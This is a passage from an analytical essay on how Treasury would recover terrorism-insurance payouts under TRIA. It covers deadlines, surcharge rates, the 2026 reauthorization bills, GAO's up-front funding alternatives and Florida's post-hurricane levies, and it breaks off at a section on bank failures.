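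But the 3 percent ceiling weakens this argument. A company that spends $100,000 a year on eligible insurance would pay at most $3,000 a year in discretionary surcharges. That could hurt a business with thin margins, but it is unlikely to cause a recession. The mandatory surcharge has no ceiling and could do more harm, yet the Secretary cannot waive it.

Critics who doubt that Treasury would collect the surcharge can cite the federal flood insurance program. In 2012 Congress voted to phase out most of the program's subsidized premiums, but it repealed some of the increases in 2014 after a public outcry about home values. In October 2017, when the program was about to exhaust its borrowing authority, Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt to Treasury. One insurer told GAO that it doubted Congress would allow Treasury to collect even the mandatory surcharge after a large attack.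 The comparison with flood insurance is imperfect because homeowners facing large premium increases are probably a stronger political force than businesses facing a 3 percent charge.

In a CBO working paper, *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, Beider and Torregrosa (2020) estimate that the program saves the government money on average, mainly because surcharges would exceed federal payments after all but exceptionally large attacks. They warn that this could change if an attack led the government not to use the surcharge as current law specifies. But current law lets the Secretary forgive the discretionary $50 billion by doing nothing, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to cancel the mandatory surcharge.

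The Act also makes the Secretary's recoupment decisions final and bars courts from reviewing them. Supporters of discretion can argue that this stops insurers and business groups from delaying the surcharge with lawsuits during a crisis, and lets the Secretary suspend collection quickly without defending the economic forecast behind the decision. But taxpayers could not challenge a Secretary who ignored the first factor and forgave the money to please businesses before an election, nor could policyholders challenge a decision to collect it for political reasons.

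Full recovery would also require every Treasury Secretary to keep collecting the surcharge for almost seven years. Treasury must notify insurers every year whether the surcharge will continue, and it can change or end the charge with reasonable notice. At least one presidential election would take place during collection, so a cautious federal budget would include little of the $50 billion. Congress could have kept the flexibility and made forgiveness harder by requiring collection unless the Secretary published reasons for a delay.

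## Collecting the surcharge: an attack in the program's last month

Suppose that on December 10, 2027, three weeks before the program expires, an attack causes $50 billion of insured losses at insurers with $25 billion of eligible premiums. Treasury pays them $36 billion and, with the 40 percent markup, must collect $50.4 billion from policyholders. Under current law, the full amount is due by September 30, 2029, less than 22 months after the attack.

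The program's expiry would not cancel the debt. Under the U.S. Treasury's published text of the Act, the program ends on December 31, 2027, but the powers to pay claims, collect surcharges and penalize insurers remain in force for attacks that happen before then. If Congress did not renew the program, businesses would still be repaying Treasury in 2028, but insurers would no longer have to offer terrorism cover and the government would not share the cost of a new attack.

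### From the attack to the first bill

The Treasury Secretary first has to certify the attack, which could take months. Mike Flood, the House bill's sponsor, told colleagues that Treasury's review has no active deadlines (Congressional Record, 2026).

Treasury must also publish an estimate of the industry's total insured losses, which determines whether mandatory recoupment applies. The Act requires this within 90 days of the attack, or by March 9, 2028 in this case. Treasury's regulation instead counts the 90 days from certification. If the Secretary certified the attack at the end of May, Treasury would have until late August under the regulation. Treasury's version may be more workable, because a loss does not legally count as an insured loss until the Secretary has certified the attack. But under that version, a slow certification leaves less time for collection.

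Treasury can require insurers to report their losses and deductibles. It would normally wait to calculate how much to recover until it had paid some claims and had credible loss figures. If waiting would make it miss the deadline, it can use projected payments instead. It would almost certainly have to do this after an attack in December 2027. It must then recalculate the amount at least once a year until the figure is final.

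To set the rate, Treasury considers the amount it must recover as a percentage of the industry's latest annual written premiums, which are the premiums on policies sold during the year. An insurer's deductible depends instead on earned premiums, which insurers count gradually over the period of cover. The examples here assume both total $250 billion. If prices rose by 20 percent after the attack, a rate based on older premiums would collect 20 percent more than planned. Treasury could lower or end the surcharge early, but its rules contain no procedure for returning a general surplus to policyholders.

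Treasury would normally announce the surcharge in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must give insurers reasonable notice. The surcharge usually starts on January 1 of the year after the announcement, so one announced in the summer of 2028 would start on January 1, 2029, nine months before the deadline. Treasury can choose another date if January 1 would not allow both reasonable notice and collection on time. It also prefers to charge for at least one full year and to extend the surcharge by whole years, which is hard when only nine months remain.

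### How the money reaches Treasury

Insurers collect the surcharge with the premium on policies that begin or renew while it is in effect. If the rate were 27 percent, a company renewing eligible insurance with a $100,000 premium on March 1, 2029 would owe an extra $27,000. Its insurer could not take a fee or commission from that money. If the company did not pay, the insurer would have the same legal remedies as for an unpaid premium.

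The rate on the first day of a policy period applies to the whole period, including premiums the insurer adds later. A one-year policy that began on December 31, 2028 would therefore carry no surcharge until it renewed, three months after the deadline. This would give customers a reason to renew early. The company with $100,000 of premiums could save $27,000 if its insurer agreed to replace its policy in December 2028 instead of waiting until March. If enough customers did this, Treasury would have to charge everyone else more.

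Insurers report their premiums each month and pay Treasury by the last business day of the following month, except for December, which they account for in an annual statement due on March 1. An insurer owes the surcharge on the premiums it has written, even if it hasn't received the cash, so one whose customers pay in installments might have to advance part of the surcharge. If an insurer later refunds part of a premium, it must normally refund the surcharge on that part too, and Treasury credits the insurer.

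Each company in a corporate group reports separately, although Treasury combines the group when it calculates the deductible. If collecting the surcharge would cost an insurer more than it would raise, the insurer can pay Treasury from its own funds instead of charging its customers. At a rate of 20 percent or more, few insurers would qualify.

Treasury can fine an insurer that fails to charge, collect or remit the surcharge, after offering it a hearing. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or the amount in dispute, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $1 million, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.7 million by 2024. An insurer that withheld $10 million could therefore be fined up to $10 million on top of the original debt. Treasury can also audit insurers' surcharge records, which they must keep for at least three years after collection ends. The fines apply only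 to insurers, so Treasury depends on insurers to pursue customers who do not pay.

### Why businesses without terrorism cover pay

The surcharge is a percentage of the whole premium for eligible insurance, not just the part that pays for terrorism cover, so businesses that declined that cover owe it too. Businesses that the attack damaged also owe it if they buy or renew an eligible policy during the collection period.

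A surcharge on terrorism premiums alone could not raise enough money. Those premiums are only 1 to 2 percent of eligible premiums, or $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year in the illustrative market. To collect $50.4 billion in one year, Treasury would need a surcharge of at least 1,000 percent. Most customers could avoid it by dropping their terrorism cover, so the surcharge would drive customers out of the market that Congress created the program to protect.

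The broad charge is harder to defend as fair. A business that declined terrorism cover would receive nothing for its own losses, yet it would help repay what Treasury spent on other businesses' claims. In the Act's opening findings, Congress linked the availability of insurance to economic growth, urban development and construction, which benefit businesses whether or not they buy terrorism cover. That is a good reason for a contractor on big city projects to contribute, but a weaker one for a small-town shop that pays the same percentage.

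### Discounts for cities, rural areas and lines of insurance

When Treasury sets the surcharge, it must consider how a uniform percentage could be unfair or harmful. In cities, it must look at the effect on commercial rents, insurance prices and the availability of office space, especially for small businesses. In rural areas and smaller commercial centers, it must consider how much businesses could lose in an attack and whether they would be subsidizing others. It must also consider how exposed each line of insurance is to terrorism.

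The cross-subsidy arises because most of a premium pays for ordinary risks such as fires and injuries. A small-town hardware store and a Manhattan office tower would pay the same percentage of their premiums, although terrorists are much more likely to attack the tower. For similar cover, the tower's premium may be higher partly because of that risk, which would raise its surcharge somewhat, but probably not enough to match the difference in risk.

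These considerations can conflict. Low exposure is a reason to charge rural businesses less, but city businesses, which are more exposed, may need relief because they already face high rents and insurance prices. If the Secretary gave both groups a discount, businesses in suburbs and medium-sized towns would pay more.

If Treasury discounts the mandatory surcharge for some policyholders, it must collect the difference from the others by the same deadline. Suppose Treasury needs a uniform rate of 26.9 percent but halves it for policies that account for a fifth of premiums. Those policyholders would pay 13.4 percent, and everyone else would pay 30.2 percent. Discounts can limit how much low-risk businesses subsidize others, but they can't reduce the total Treasury must collect.

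Treasury could fairly easily vary the rate by line of insurance, since insurers' annual surcharge statements already divide premiums by line. Varying it by location would be harder because the statements do not show where the insured property is, and one policy can cover a retail chain's shops in Manhattan and in small towns. Treasury's rules do not specify how an insurer would divide such a policy's premium among locations. With less than two years to collect the money, Treasury would probably choose a single national rate or a few rates by line.

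### Can Treasury meet the deadline?

The 3 percent ceiling applies only to discretionary surcharges, so Treasury can set the mandatory rate as high as it needs to. The rate depends mainly on how many months of policies Treasury can charge before September 30, 2029. The table assumes that policies with the same total value begin or renew each month.

| Start of surcharge | Months of policies charged | Premiums charged ($ billions) | Rate needed to collect $50.4 billion |
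|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2028 | 15 | 312.5 | 16.1% |
| October 1, 2028 | 12 | 250.0 | 20.2% |
| January 1, 2029 | 9 | 187.5 | 26.9% |
| January 1, 2029, counting only money that reaches Treasury by the deadline | 8 | 166.7 | 30.2% |

The last row reflects the delay in remittance, because insurers would not send Treasury the surcharge on September's premiums until the end of October. The Act requires the Secretary to collect the money by September 30, which suggests that money insurers still held would not count. Many commercial policies renew on January 1, so a surcharge starting that day would probably apply to more than nine months' worth of premiums and could be somewhat lower.

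Collecting $50.4 billion would take about 15 percent of the industry's actual 2025 premiums of $327.0 billion, or 21 percent of nine months' worth. But the actual retention is also higher, at about $62.5 billion expected for 2027. A loss of that size on the same insurers would require Treasury to collect $64.4 billion, which would bring the rates back to about 20 and 26 percent.

If Treasury charged 26.9 percent for nine months and then stopped, companies that renewed in the last three months of 2029 would pay nothing. If it kept the same rate for the full year it prefers, it would collect $67.2 billion, or $16.8 billion more than the law requires. Starting in October 2028 would avoid this problem by giving Treasury a full year of renewals, but it would shorten the notice period.

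A bad loss estimate would make the charge even more uneven. Suppose Treasury first expects the attack to cost $30 billion. It would pay $20 billion of that and have to recover $28 billion, so it would set a rate of about 15 percent from January 2029. If it then raised its estimate to $50 billion and changed the rate on April 1, it would have to charge about 33 percent on policies starting in the next six months. Two similar businesses could pay very different amounts because one renewed in March and the other in April.

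Treasury's rule loosens the deadline by tying the amount due by September 30, 2029 to the federal payments Treasury has made by then. If Treasury had paid only $27 billion of its $36 billion share, it would apparently have to collect $37.8 billion by the deadline, which would take a nine-month rate of about 20 percent. The rule could matter a lot after an attack with many injuries, because workers' compensation claims can take years to pay. The Act contains no such qualification, and the rule sets no date for recovering the rest.

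The date of the attack matters more than any of this. If an identical attack had happened in January 2024, Treasury could have started the surcharge in January 2025 and spread it over four years and nine months, so a rate of 4.2 percent would have been enough. The collection deadline is the same for both attacks, so businesses would pay more than six times that rate after the December 2027 attack unless the surcharge started early.

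### Where 133 and 140 percent came from

Congress first added a markup to mandatory recoupment in 2007, when it required Treasury to collect 133 percent of the amount. It raised the markup to 140 percent in 2015. The best explanation for the 133 percent figure is how CBO, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, accounts for taxes.

Businesses can deduct the surcharge from their taxable income, and federal estimators have long assumed that each dollar collected through many charges of this kind reduces other tax revenue by about 25 cents. Treasury would then have to collect about $1.33 for the government to net $1. A 133 percent surcharge would therefore make mandatory recoupment pay for itself in the budget estimate.

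The match is close enough to take seriously, but taxes may not be the only reason for the markup. GAO reported that CBO also treats part of the current markup as payment for risk.

The same arithmetic does not fully explain why Congress chose 140 percent instead of 133. With a 25 percent tax offset, 140 percent would leave the government with $1.05 for each dollar of mandatory recoupment. Congress may have wanted the extra five cents to pay for federal spending that the surcharge would not recover, or for other parts of the 2015 law. Budget scoring is still the most likely reason for a markup of this kind.

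The 25 percent offset alone does not seem to explain CBO's latest estimate. According to the Congressional Record, CBO found that the House bill would raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. If the government gained only five cents for each dollar it spent, it would have to spend more than $20 billion, not several billion, to reduce the deficit by that much. CBO may now assume a smaller loss of tax revenue, or it may expect a larger share of the surcharges than of the claim payments to fall within the period it measures.

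Without the markup, Treasury would have to collect $36 billion after the December 2027 attack, and businesses would pay a nine-month rate of 19.2 percent instead of 26.9 percent.

### Why the deadlines follow the calendar

Under current law, Treasury had to complete mandatory recoupment by September 30, 2024 for any attack before 2023. For attacks in 2023, it had to collect 35 percent by that date and must collect the rest by September 30, 2029. The 2029 deadline also applies to every attack from 2024 onward.

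These dates fit the federal budget calendar, though they make little sense as repayment periods. The government's fiscal year ends on September 30, and CBO normally estimates a bill's effects over five and ten fiscal years. Congress wrote the current dates into the reauthorization that became law in December 2019, during fiscal year 2020. Counting 2020 as the first year, the deadlines fall on the last days of the fifth and tenth.

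Money Treasury collects after the tenth year does not count in the ten-year estimate. Without a deadline, CBO might have to assume that Treasury would pay claims during those ten years and recover some of the money later, which would make the extension look more expensive. The 35 percent rule for 2023 attacks probably served a similar purpose by bringing some of the revenue into the first five years.

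The new bills follow the same pattern. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4395, as introduced in April, would move the deadlines to September 30 of 2031 and 2036. The House bill, H.R. 7128, would make the same changes. Those dates are the last days of the fifth and tenth fiscal years after 2026, the fiscal year in which both chambers voted, so they almost certainly came from budget scoring.

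### What the 2026 bills would change

The U.S. House of Representatives passed its *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) on June 29 by 373 votes to 15, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned electric utilities. The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, Hemenway reported. Both bills would extend the program for seven years, but Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that they differ on key thresholds.

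The House bill would raise the minimum loss at which the Secretary can certify an attack from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onward, whereas the Senate bill as introduced would not change it. The House bill would also require Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it, and normally to decide whether to certify the attack within 90 days of the announcement. If Treasury needed more information, it could extend the review to as much as a year after the damage. But the bill sets no deadline for starting a review. If Treasury took the full year after the December 2027 attack and kept its current rule for the loss estimate, the estimate might not appear until March 2029.

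Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Supporters had also offered the Senate measure as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, according to APPA, so it could still pass as part of that bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and lawmakers must reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then, according to The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained*.

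For recoupment, the main effect of either bill would be to give Treasury more time after a December 2027 attack.

| Date of attack | Deadline under current law | Deadline under either bill |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | September 30, 2029 | September 30, 2031 |
| December 2029 | Program expired | September 30, 2031 |
| December 2030 | Program expired | 35% by September 30, 2031; the rest by September 30, 2036 |
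| January 2031 | Program expired | September 30, 2036 |
| December 2034 | Program expired | September 30, 2036 |

With two extra years, a surcharge starting in January 2029 could raise $50.4 billion at about 7.3 percent instead of 26.9 percent. Congress could probably grant the same extension after an attack, because the bills would change the deadline for every attack up to the end of 2029.

But neither bill would fix the underlying problem, because an attack in December 2029, or in December 2034, the extended program's last month, would again leave Treasury less than 22 months to collect. An attack in December 2030 could be even harder to handle, because Treasury would have to collect 35 percent of the surcharge, or $17.6 billion in this example, within about nine months. If it could not start charging until July 2031, it would need a rate of about 28 percent for three months, unless its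 slow payment of claims reduced the amount due.

Congress could instead give Treasury a fixed period after each attack to collect the surcharge. If that period ran for five years from December 10, 2027, and the surcharge started in January 2029, the rate would be about 5 percent. But a five-year period after an attack in December 2034 would run until December 2039. Much of the revenue would fall outside CBO's ten-year estimate, so the bill would look more expensive even if Treasury eventually collected the same amount.

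## Charging before the attack instead: the GAO's comparison

Treasury might need a smaller surcharge after an attack if businesses had already been paying for the federal backstop. In the 2015 reauthorization, Congress told GAO to examine other ways of funding the program. GAO published the results in January 2017 as report GAO-17-62, *Market Challenges May Exist for Current Structure and Alternative Approaches*.

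GAO contacted 12 insurers and interviewed six, which together held 17 percent of eligible premiums. It also interviewed four reinsurers, four state regulators, insurance brokers, trade associations, a rating agency, academic researchers and government officials. GAO warned that the insurers' answers might not represent the industry. Insurers also have an interest in keeping a backstop they don't pay for, and GAO's list of interviewees includes no group that represents policyholders. The insurers' predictions that an up-front charge would be unworkable therefore deserve some caution. GAO's own calculations are more useful, though they depend on uncertain assumptions about how businesses react to higher prices.

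### The alternatives

GAO examined two kinds of federal charge. One, a "premium-like" charge, would pay for the federal share of losses in advance and could replace recoupment. Treasury could vary it with risk or set a flat rate, and could collect it from insurers or their customers.

A "backstop charge" would be a fee for the government's promise to pay, and Treasury would still recover what it paid out through recoupment. Britain's terrorism insurance program pays its government such a fee every year for an unlimited line of credit. The fee does not have to cover expected losses, so the government can set it without a precise estimate of the risk.

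GAO also considered making insurers set money aside themselves. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators agree on standards, had proposed letting insurers build tax-deductible reserves for natural catastrophes over 20 years. A similar reserve for terrorism would require changing the accounting rules, which let an insurer record a reserve only for a loss that has already happened. Another option was to add terrorism to the risks that determine how much capital an insurer must hold.

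House proposals from 2005 and 2014 went further by having insurers put part of their terrorism premiums, half in one version, into separate accounts held on Treasury's behalf. After an attack, an insurer would first use its account for its own terrorism losses. Treasury could then use what was left for the federal share and repay insurers once the surcharge had recovered the money. Terrorism premiums were $3.7 billion in 2019, according to Webel. If insurers set aside half that amount every year, the accounts would take about 24 years to reach $43.6 billion, the lower of two targets that GAO considered.

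### Price and take-up

To price the federal promise, GAO looked at what other countries' terrorism insurance programs paid private reinsurers, usually 2 to 3 percent of the amount insured. At 2.5 percent, cover for a maximum federal payment of about $65 billion would cost $1.6 billion a year. This figure is rough because Australia's program had bought less than $2 billion of cover, and nobody knows what reinsurers would charge for more than 30 times as much.

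GAO then estimated how many customers such a charge would drive away. Based on a 2015 study by the economists Erwann Michel-Kerjan, Paul Raschky and Howard Kunreuther, it assumed that purchases of commercial insurance fall by an average of 0.63 percent for every 1 percent increase in price.

If only businesses with terrorism cover paid the $1.6 billion, the price of that cover would rise by about 16 percent and take-up would fall by about 10 percent. Spreading the same charge over all eligible insurance would raise prices by 0.8 percent and reduce purchases by 0.5 percent. GAO assumed that terrorism premiums were about $10 billion a year, which now looks much too high. If they were $3.7 billion, as Webel reports, charging only businesses with terrorism cover would raise its price by about 43 percent.

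Insurers could also avoid a charge on terrorism premiums by including those premiums in the general price of a policy. They already provide 30 to 35 percent of terrorism cover without a separate charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*. An up-front charge would therefore need a broad base for the same reason the surcharge does.

GAO modeled recoupment after a $40 billion attack affecting insurers with the same premiums as the four largest. After an attack in 2017, when the deadline for collecting was closest, the surcharge would have raised prices by about 6 percent for two years and cut purchases by 4 percent. After an attack in 2019, with almost five years to collect, it would have raised prices by about 3 percent and cut purchases by 2 percent.

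The example of an attack in December 2027 is much worse than either. If businesses responded to a 26.9 percent surcharge the way GAO assumed, Treasury would have to raise it to about 34 percent to collect the same sum from fewer premiums. The true figure might be lower, because states require workers' compensation and lenders often require property cover.

GAO also estimated price increases assuming that insurers would raise prices by more than the charge to make up for lost customers. This made the increases nearly three times as large, but the assumption is hard to believe. If demand is as unresponsive as GAO assumed, insurers as a group could already earn more by raising prices. Competition presumably stops them, and a new charge would not remove that competition.

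GAO used the same method when it warned that discretionary recoupment could take 28 years after a $100 billion attack. That method counts only the growth in total premiums as money for Treasury, although Treasury could collect up to 3 percent of every eligible premium. GAO's simpler method gives a recoupment period of ten years.

### Insurers' capacity and federal exposure

Insurers and state regulators objected most to the separate accounts. An insurer could not use money reserved for terrorism losses to pay hurricane claims, so the accounts might make insolvency more likely after more common disasters. GAO noted that most US insurers hold several times the capital that states require, so many could probably fund an account without raising new money. The other set-asides would leave the money available for any kind of loss and would probably have little effect on prices or capacity.

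None of the designs would remove the risk to the government. A new fund would start empty, and a charge of 0.8 percent of premiums in the illustrative $250 billion market would raise $2 billion a year. The fund would need 18 years to cover the $36 billion that Treasury would pay after the concentrated $50 billion attack. If the attack came after three years, the fund would hold $6 billion and Treasury would have to cover the other $30 billion. The new charge could therefore reduce a post-event levy, but it could not safely replace one for decades. GAO pointed out that Congress could limit the government's exposure by keeping recoupment alongside the new charge.

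GAO also estimated the size of the current program's subsidy. The free backstop would be worth up to $1.6 billion a year if nobody expected Treasury to recover its payments, and the subsidy would be zero if Treasury were certain to recover everything. The cost of charging nothing in advance therefore depends largely on whether the government will collect afterward.

### Setting a premium without a frequency

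An insurer normally starts with the expected loss when setting a price. If an attack that costs the government $F$ has probability $p$ each year, the average yearly cost is $pF$. GAO assumed three different frequencies for the $65 billion federal payment and calculated how much prices would have to rise under each.

| Assumed frequency | Charge on terrorism cover only | Charge on all eligible lines | Charge on all property and casualty insurance |
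|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 33.2% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Once in 50 years | 13.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Once in 100 years | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

These frequencies are assumptions, and the plausible range may be much wider. A payment of $65 billion once in 20 years costs an average of $3.25 billion a year. One modeling firm put the yearly chance of conventional attacks exceeding the annual cap at 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the average cost would be about $33 million a year, a hundredth as much, although smaller attacks would add to it.

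The program went from 2003 to 2025 without a very large attack, but 23 years is far too short a period to show how often to expect one. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 20 each year, there would still be a 31 percent chance of going 23 years without one. If it were 1 in 100, there would be a 79 percent chance. The quiet period therefore makes the higher frequency less likely but doesn't rule it out. Past attacks are also a weaker guide than past hurricanes, because terrorists choose their targets and change tactics.

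Insurers charge for terrorism cover, but the Act limits their losses. They worry more about how much cover they sell in one place than about its exact price. Some cap their total exposure within a few hundred feet of a landmark. For workers' compensation, one rating organization sets a single terrorism rate for each of 38 states. A federal premium based on these prices would have the same weaknesses.

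Still, charging nothing in advance is also a pricing decision, and it is fair to taxpayers only if Treasury later recovers the full cost, including interest and payment for the risk it took.

### The case for waiting

After an attack, Treasury knows roughly how much money it needs. A state regulator told GAO that this would make a fair charge easier to achieve. But a levy after the attack is better for raising the right total than for dividing it according to risk, because the size of the loss doesn't show how much risk each business was running beforehand. Two equally exposed office towers, for example, should have paid the same premium even if terrorists later destroyed only one.

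Charging after an attack also lets businesses keep their money if no attack happens. At GAO's price of $1.6 billion a year, they would have paid about $37 billion between 2003 and 2025 for a program that never paid a claim. But they had protection during those years, just as fire insurance protects a homeowner even if the house never burns down. If the government had saved the $37 billion, it would also have covered the federal share of the $50 billion attack.

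It is doubtful that the government would have saved money collected before an attack. Federal funds usually hold Treasury securities, while the government spends the cash. After an attack, Treasury would have to borrow from the public to redeem those securities, much as it would without a fund. The fund would have helped only if Congress had borrowed less before the attack, and a large balance might tempt Congress to spend more or lower the charge. Keeping the money in separate accounts at insurers would put it out of Congress's reach but tie up the insurers' capital.

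Recoupment is also simpler to run while there are no attacks. Treasury officials estimated that they would need 15 to 20 more staff to run an up-front charge, but that is a trivial expense for a program that would collect more than a billion dollars a year.

### The case against waiting

A uniform surcharge doesn't reward a business for reducing its risk. A landlord who hires guards and installs barriers pays the same percentage as one who does neither. Insurers told GAO that such measures might achieve little because terrorists could switch to another target, and a regulator said prevention was mainly the federal government's job. Insurers also bear part of any loss, so they have some reason to favor safer customers. One insurer told GAO that it considered guards, fences and intrusion alarms when deciding whom to insure.

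A flat premium would not reward precautions either. The price would have to vary with risk, which is the hardest part to get right. The objection is stronger when those who pay control the danger, as AI developers do. The government can also require precautions directly. Hermann reports in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that GAO has said any federal response to cyberterrorism losses should include measures such as cybersecurity requirements or incentives for stronger controls.

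With an up-front charge, companies founded after an attack would not have to pay for protection they never had. Businesses that decline terrorism cover would probably still have to pay, because the charge, like the post-event surcharge, would need a broad base of policyholders.

The surcharge could also arrive during a recession, and its high rate would make this worse. Without the 40 percent markup, a 19.2 percent surcharge for nine months would recover the $36 billion in the earlier example, as would a 0.8 percent charge for 18 years. In standard tax theory, the harm from discouraging purchases grows roughly with the square of the rate, so the short surcharge would do about 24 times as much harm for the same revenue.

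This is a good argument for a long collection period, but that period could come after the attack. Treasury could borrow the money and then charge 0.8 percent for 18 years, or somewhat longer if it also had to recover the interest. The Act's deadlines prevent this. GAO says they were a response to a Senate rule against bills that would increase the deficit over periods of six and 11 years. An annual premium would probably make the rule easier to meet without a short deadline, because revenue would start immediately.

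The best reason to collect some money in advance is that the government might not collect it later. GAO warned that large price increases could weaken the political will to carry out even mandatory recoupment. The Real Estate Roundtable argues that mandatory recoupment lets the program operate "at almost no cost to taxpayers", which is true only if Treasury imposes the surcharge. Politicians cannot cancel a payment that businesses have already made, although they can hold down premiums, as Congress did with flood insurance.

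### The debate since 2020

More recent work has focused on whether the backstop should continue. In 2020 GAO found that terrorism insurance was generally available and affordable, and that insurers would probably charge more without federal loss sharing. These findings support having a backstop, but they don't show that the government should provide it without an up-front charge. GAO's 2025 statement on the program relied on reports it published between 2014 and 2022.

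FDD (2026), a think tank, has asked Treasury to recommend a separate reinsurance program for cyber risks, also with a recoupment mechanism to protect taxpayers. An amendment to the 2026 reauthorization bill would have required a study of an annual participation fee for insurers. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 49 to 2, according to Hermann. The amendment would also have cut the federal share from 80 to 70 percent and shortened the extension to five years, so members may have opposed it for reasons other than the fee study.

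## Levies collected after hurricanes and bank failures

Nobody knows whether Treasury would collect TRIA's surcharge in full, but governments have collected similar charges after other disasters. Two public bodies in Florida added a percentage to insurance bills for about eight years to pay for the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged large banks for the March 2023 failures of two competitors. To compare these levies with TRIA, we need to know who paid, whether they were solvent, whether the levy base shrank, and whether the government kept collecting until it had recovered the money.

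### Florida after eight hurricanes

Wilma, the last of the eight hurricanes that hit Florida in those two years, left two state bodies short of money: Citizens Property Insurance Corporation and the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund. Citizens is a nonprofit insurer that the state created for property owners who struggle to find private cover. The fund reimburses private insurers for part of their hurricane losses.

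The Catastrophe Fund charges insurers premiums in advance, so Florida had some money set aside when the storms came, but the fund ran out after Wilma and borrowed about $2.6 billion to pay what it owed insurers (Insurance Journal, 2014). Citizens had a deficit of more than $1.7 billion. State lawmakers covered part of that with public money, according to the Citizens press release in Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Citizens Property Insurance Approves July 1, 2015 End to Surcharge*. Citizens then borrowed nearly $1 billion in 2007 (Claims Journal, 2014).

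Citizens and the Catastrophe Fund both borrowed by selling bonds backed by future assessments, which were percentage charges on insurance bills. The bonds raised cash to pay claims long before policyholders had paid the assessments, and the state promised to use them to repay investors over the following years.

Citizens put the total cost of its ten-year bonds at $1.38 billion, which suggests that borrowing added roughly $400 million in interest and other expenses. The Bond Buyer's *Florida Insurer to Defease $418M in Tax-Exempts* gives $1.38 billion as the amount borrowed, but that is hard to reconcile with the lower figure in Claims Journal.

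The table compares the two levies. Citizens' rates come from its *2005 HRA Emergency Assessments*, and the Catastrophe Fund's rates and revenue come from Insurance Journal's *Florida 1.3% Hurricane Tax to End in January* (2014). Citizens' revenue figure comes from a business lobby, the Florida Chamber of Commerce, in *Did You Know Floridians Paid $1.5 Billion in Hidden “Hurricane Taxes”*.

| | Citizens | Catastrophe Fund |
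|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | Nearly $1 billion | About $2.6 billion |
| First rate | 1.4% from July 2007 | 1% from 2007 |
| Later rate | 1% from July 2011 | 1.3% from 2011 |
| Collected by 2014 | Over $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Planned end | Mid-2017 | Mid-2016 |
| Actual end, for new and renewed policies | July 1, 2015 | January 1, 2015 |

### Who paid for the hurricanes

The Catastrophe Fund's assessment applied to most property and casualty insurance in the state, with exceptions such as federal flood and crop policies. Car insurance was included, so a driver who rented an apartment far from the coast helped pay for damaged beach houses. Churches, charities, local governments and school boards also paid, according to the Florida Chamber of Commerce's *Elimination of Hurricane Tax Assessments Means More Money in the Pockets* (2014).

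Accounts differ on whether the Citizens levy also applied to car insurance. Claims Journal says it did, while The Bond Buyer describes a surcharge on property insurance only. The revenue suggests that the Citizens levy had a narrower base than the Catastrophe Fund's. At the Catastrophe Fund's rates, revenue of $2.9 billion implies about $35 billion of premiums a year. The same calculation for Citizens gives about half as much.

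Most of these payers were solvent because a hurricane damages only part of a state, and people outside its path keep their incomes. They also had good reasons to stay insured, since Florida requires drivers to carry insurance and mortgage lenders require it on homes. The charges were small enough that few people would have dropped a policy to avoid them. A household that spent $3,000 a year on insurance subject to both levies would have paid about $560 in charges over eight years.

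The levy base also held up, even though collection ran through the 2008 financial crisis and a severe housing slump in Florida. The base grew, which allowed Citizens to cut its rate, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida’s Citizens Pays Off Bond, Drops Surcharge 2 Years Early* (2014). The Catastrophe Fund raised its rate in 2011. It still had $675 million of bonds to repay in 2015 and 2016.

### Why Florida kept collecting

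Florida finished collecting both levies. An assessment of this kind lasts as long as the bonds it repays are outstanding, according to Radey Law's *Citizens Emergency Assessment Ends by July 1* (2015). In 2013 the Citizens board accepted its managers' recommendation to keep the charge at 1 percent for another year. A year later, growth in the insurance market let Citizens set aside enough money to pay off its remaining $418 million of debt, and the board voted to end the charge two years early.

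In June 2014, the Florida Cabinet, a group of the state's top elected officials, voted to end the Catastrophe Fund's assessment 18 months early. It was an election year and ending the charge was popular, but the fund was able to pay off its bonds. By then it had $12.95 billion available, according to the state regulator's statement in PropertyCasualty360 (2014).

Florida owed this money to private investors, which probably made its promise to collect more credible, because canceling the assessment early would have meant finding the money elsewhere or defaulting. TRIA has no such investors, so if Congress canceled the surcharge, Treasury would bear the loss, and taxpayers might hardly notice it among the government's other debts. Congress could copy Florida by selling bonds backed by the surcharge, although investors would probably want a higher interest rate than on ordinary Treasury debt.

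It also helped that no hurricane made landfall in Florida between Wilma and the decision to end the Catastrophe Fund's charge, according to CBS News' *'Hurricane Tax' On Insurance Policies To End 18 Months Early*. Another bad season would have added new assessments to the old ones. Suppose it had left the two bodies $35 billion short, about a year's premiums in the Catastrophe Fund's levy base. Repaying that over 30 years at 4 percent interest would have taken almost 6 percent of those premiums every year, and a third bad season could have come before the debt was repaid.

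Critics called the assessments a "hurricane tax", and the Florida Chamber of Commerce complained that they were hidden. Citizens estimated that its charge had cost some Floridians more than $1,000, but at the rates it charged, a household would have had to spend over $10,000 a year on insurance to pay that much, even over the full eight years.

A better objection is that many of the people who pay had little to do with the risk. Being required by law doesn't make the charge fair to an inland driver, though it left officials little choice. Insurance Journal reported that state law requires an assessment whenever the Catastrophe Fund lacks the cash to pay insurers. A broad charge is easier to justify for the Catastrophe Fund, which supports home insurers across the state, than for Citizens, whose customers are mostly people private insurers would not take. But if Citizens had charged only its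 own customers, it would have needed a much higher rate, and many of them had just suffered hurricane damage.

### Two bank failures and a bill for $16.3 billion

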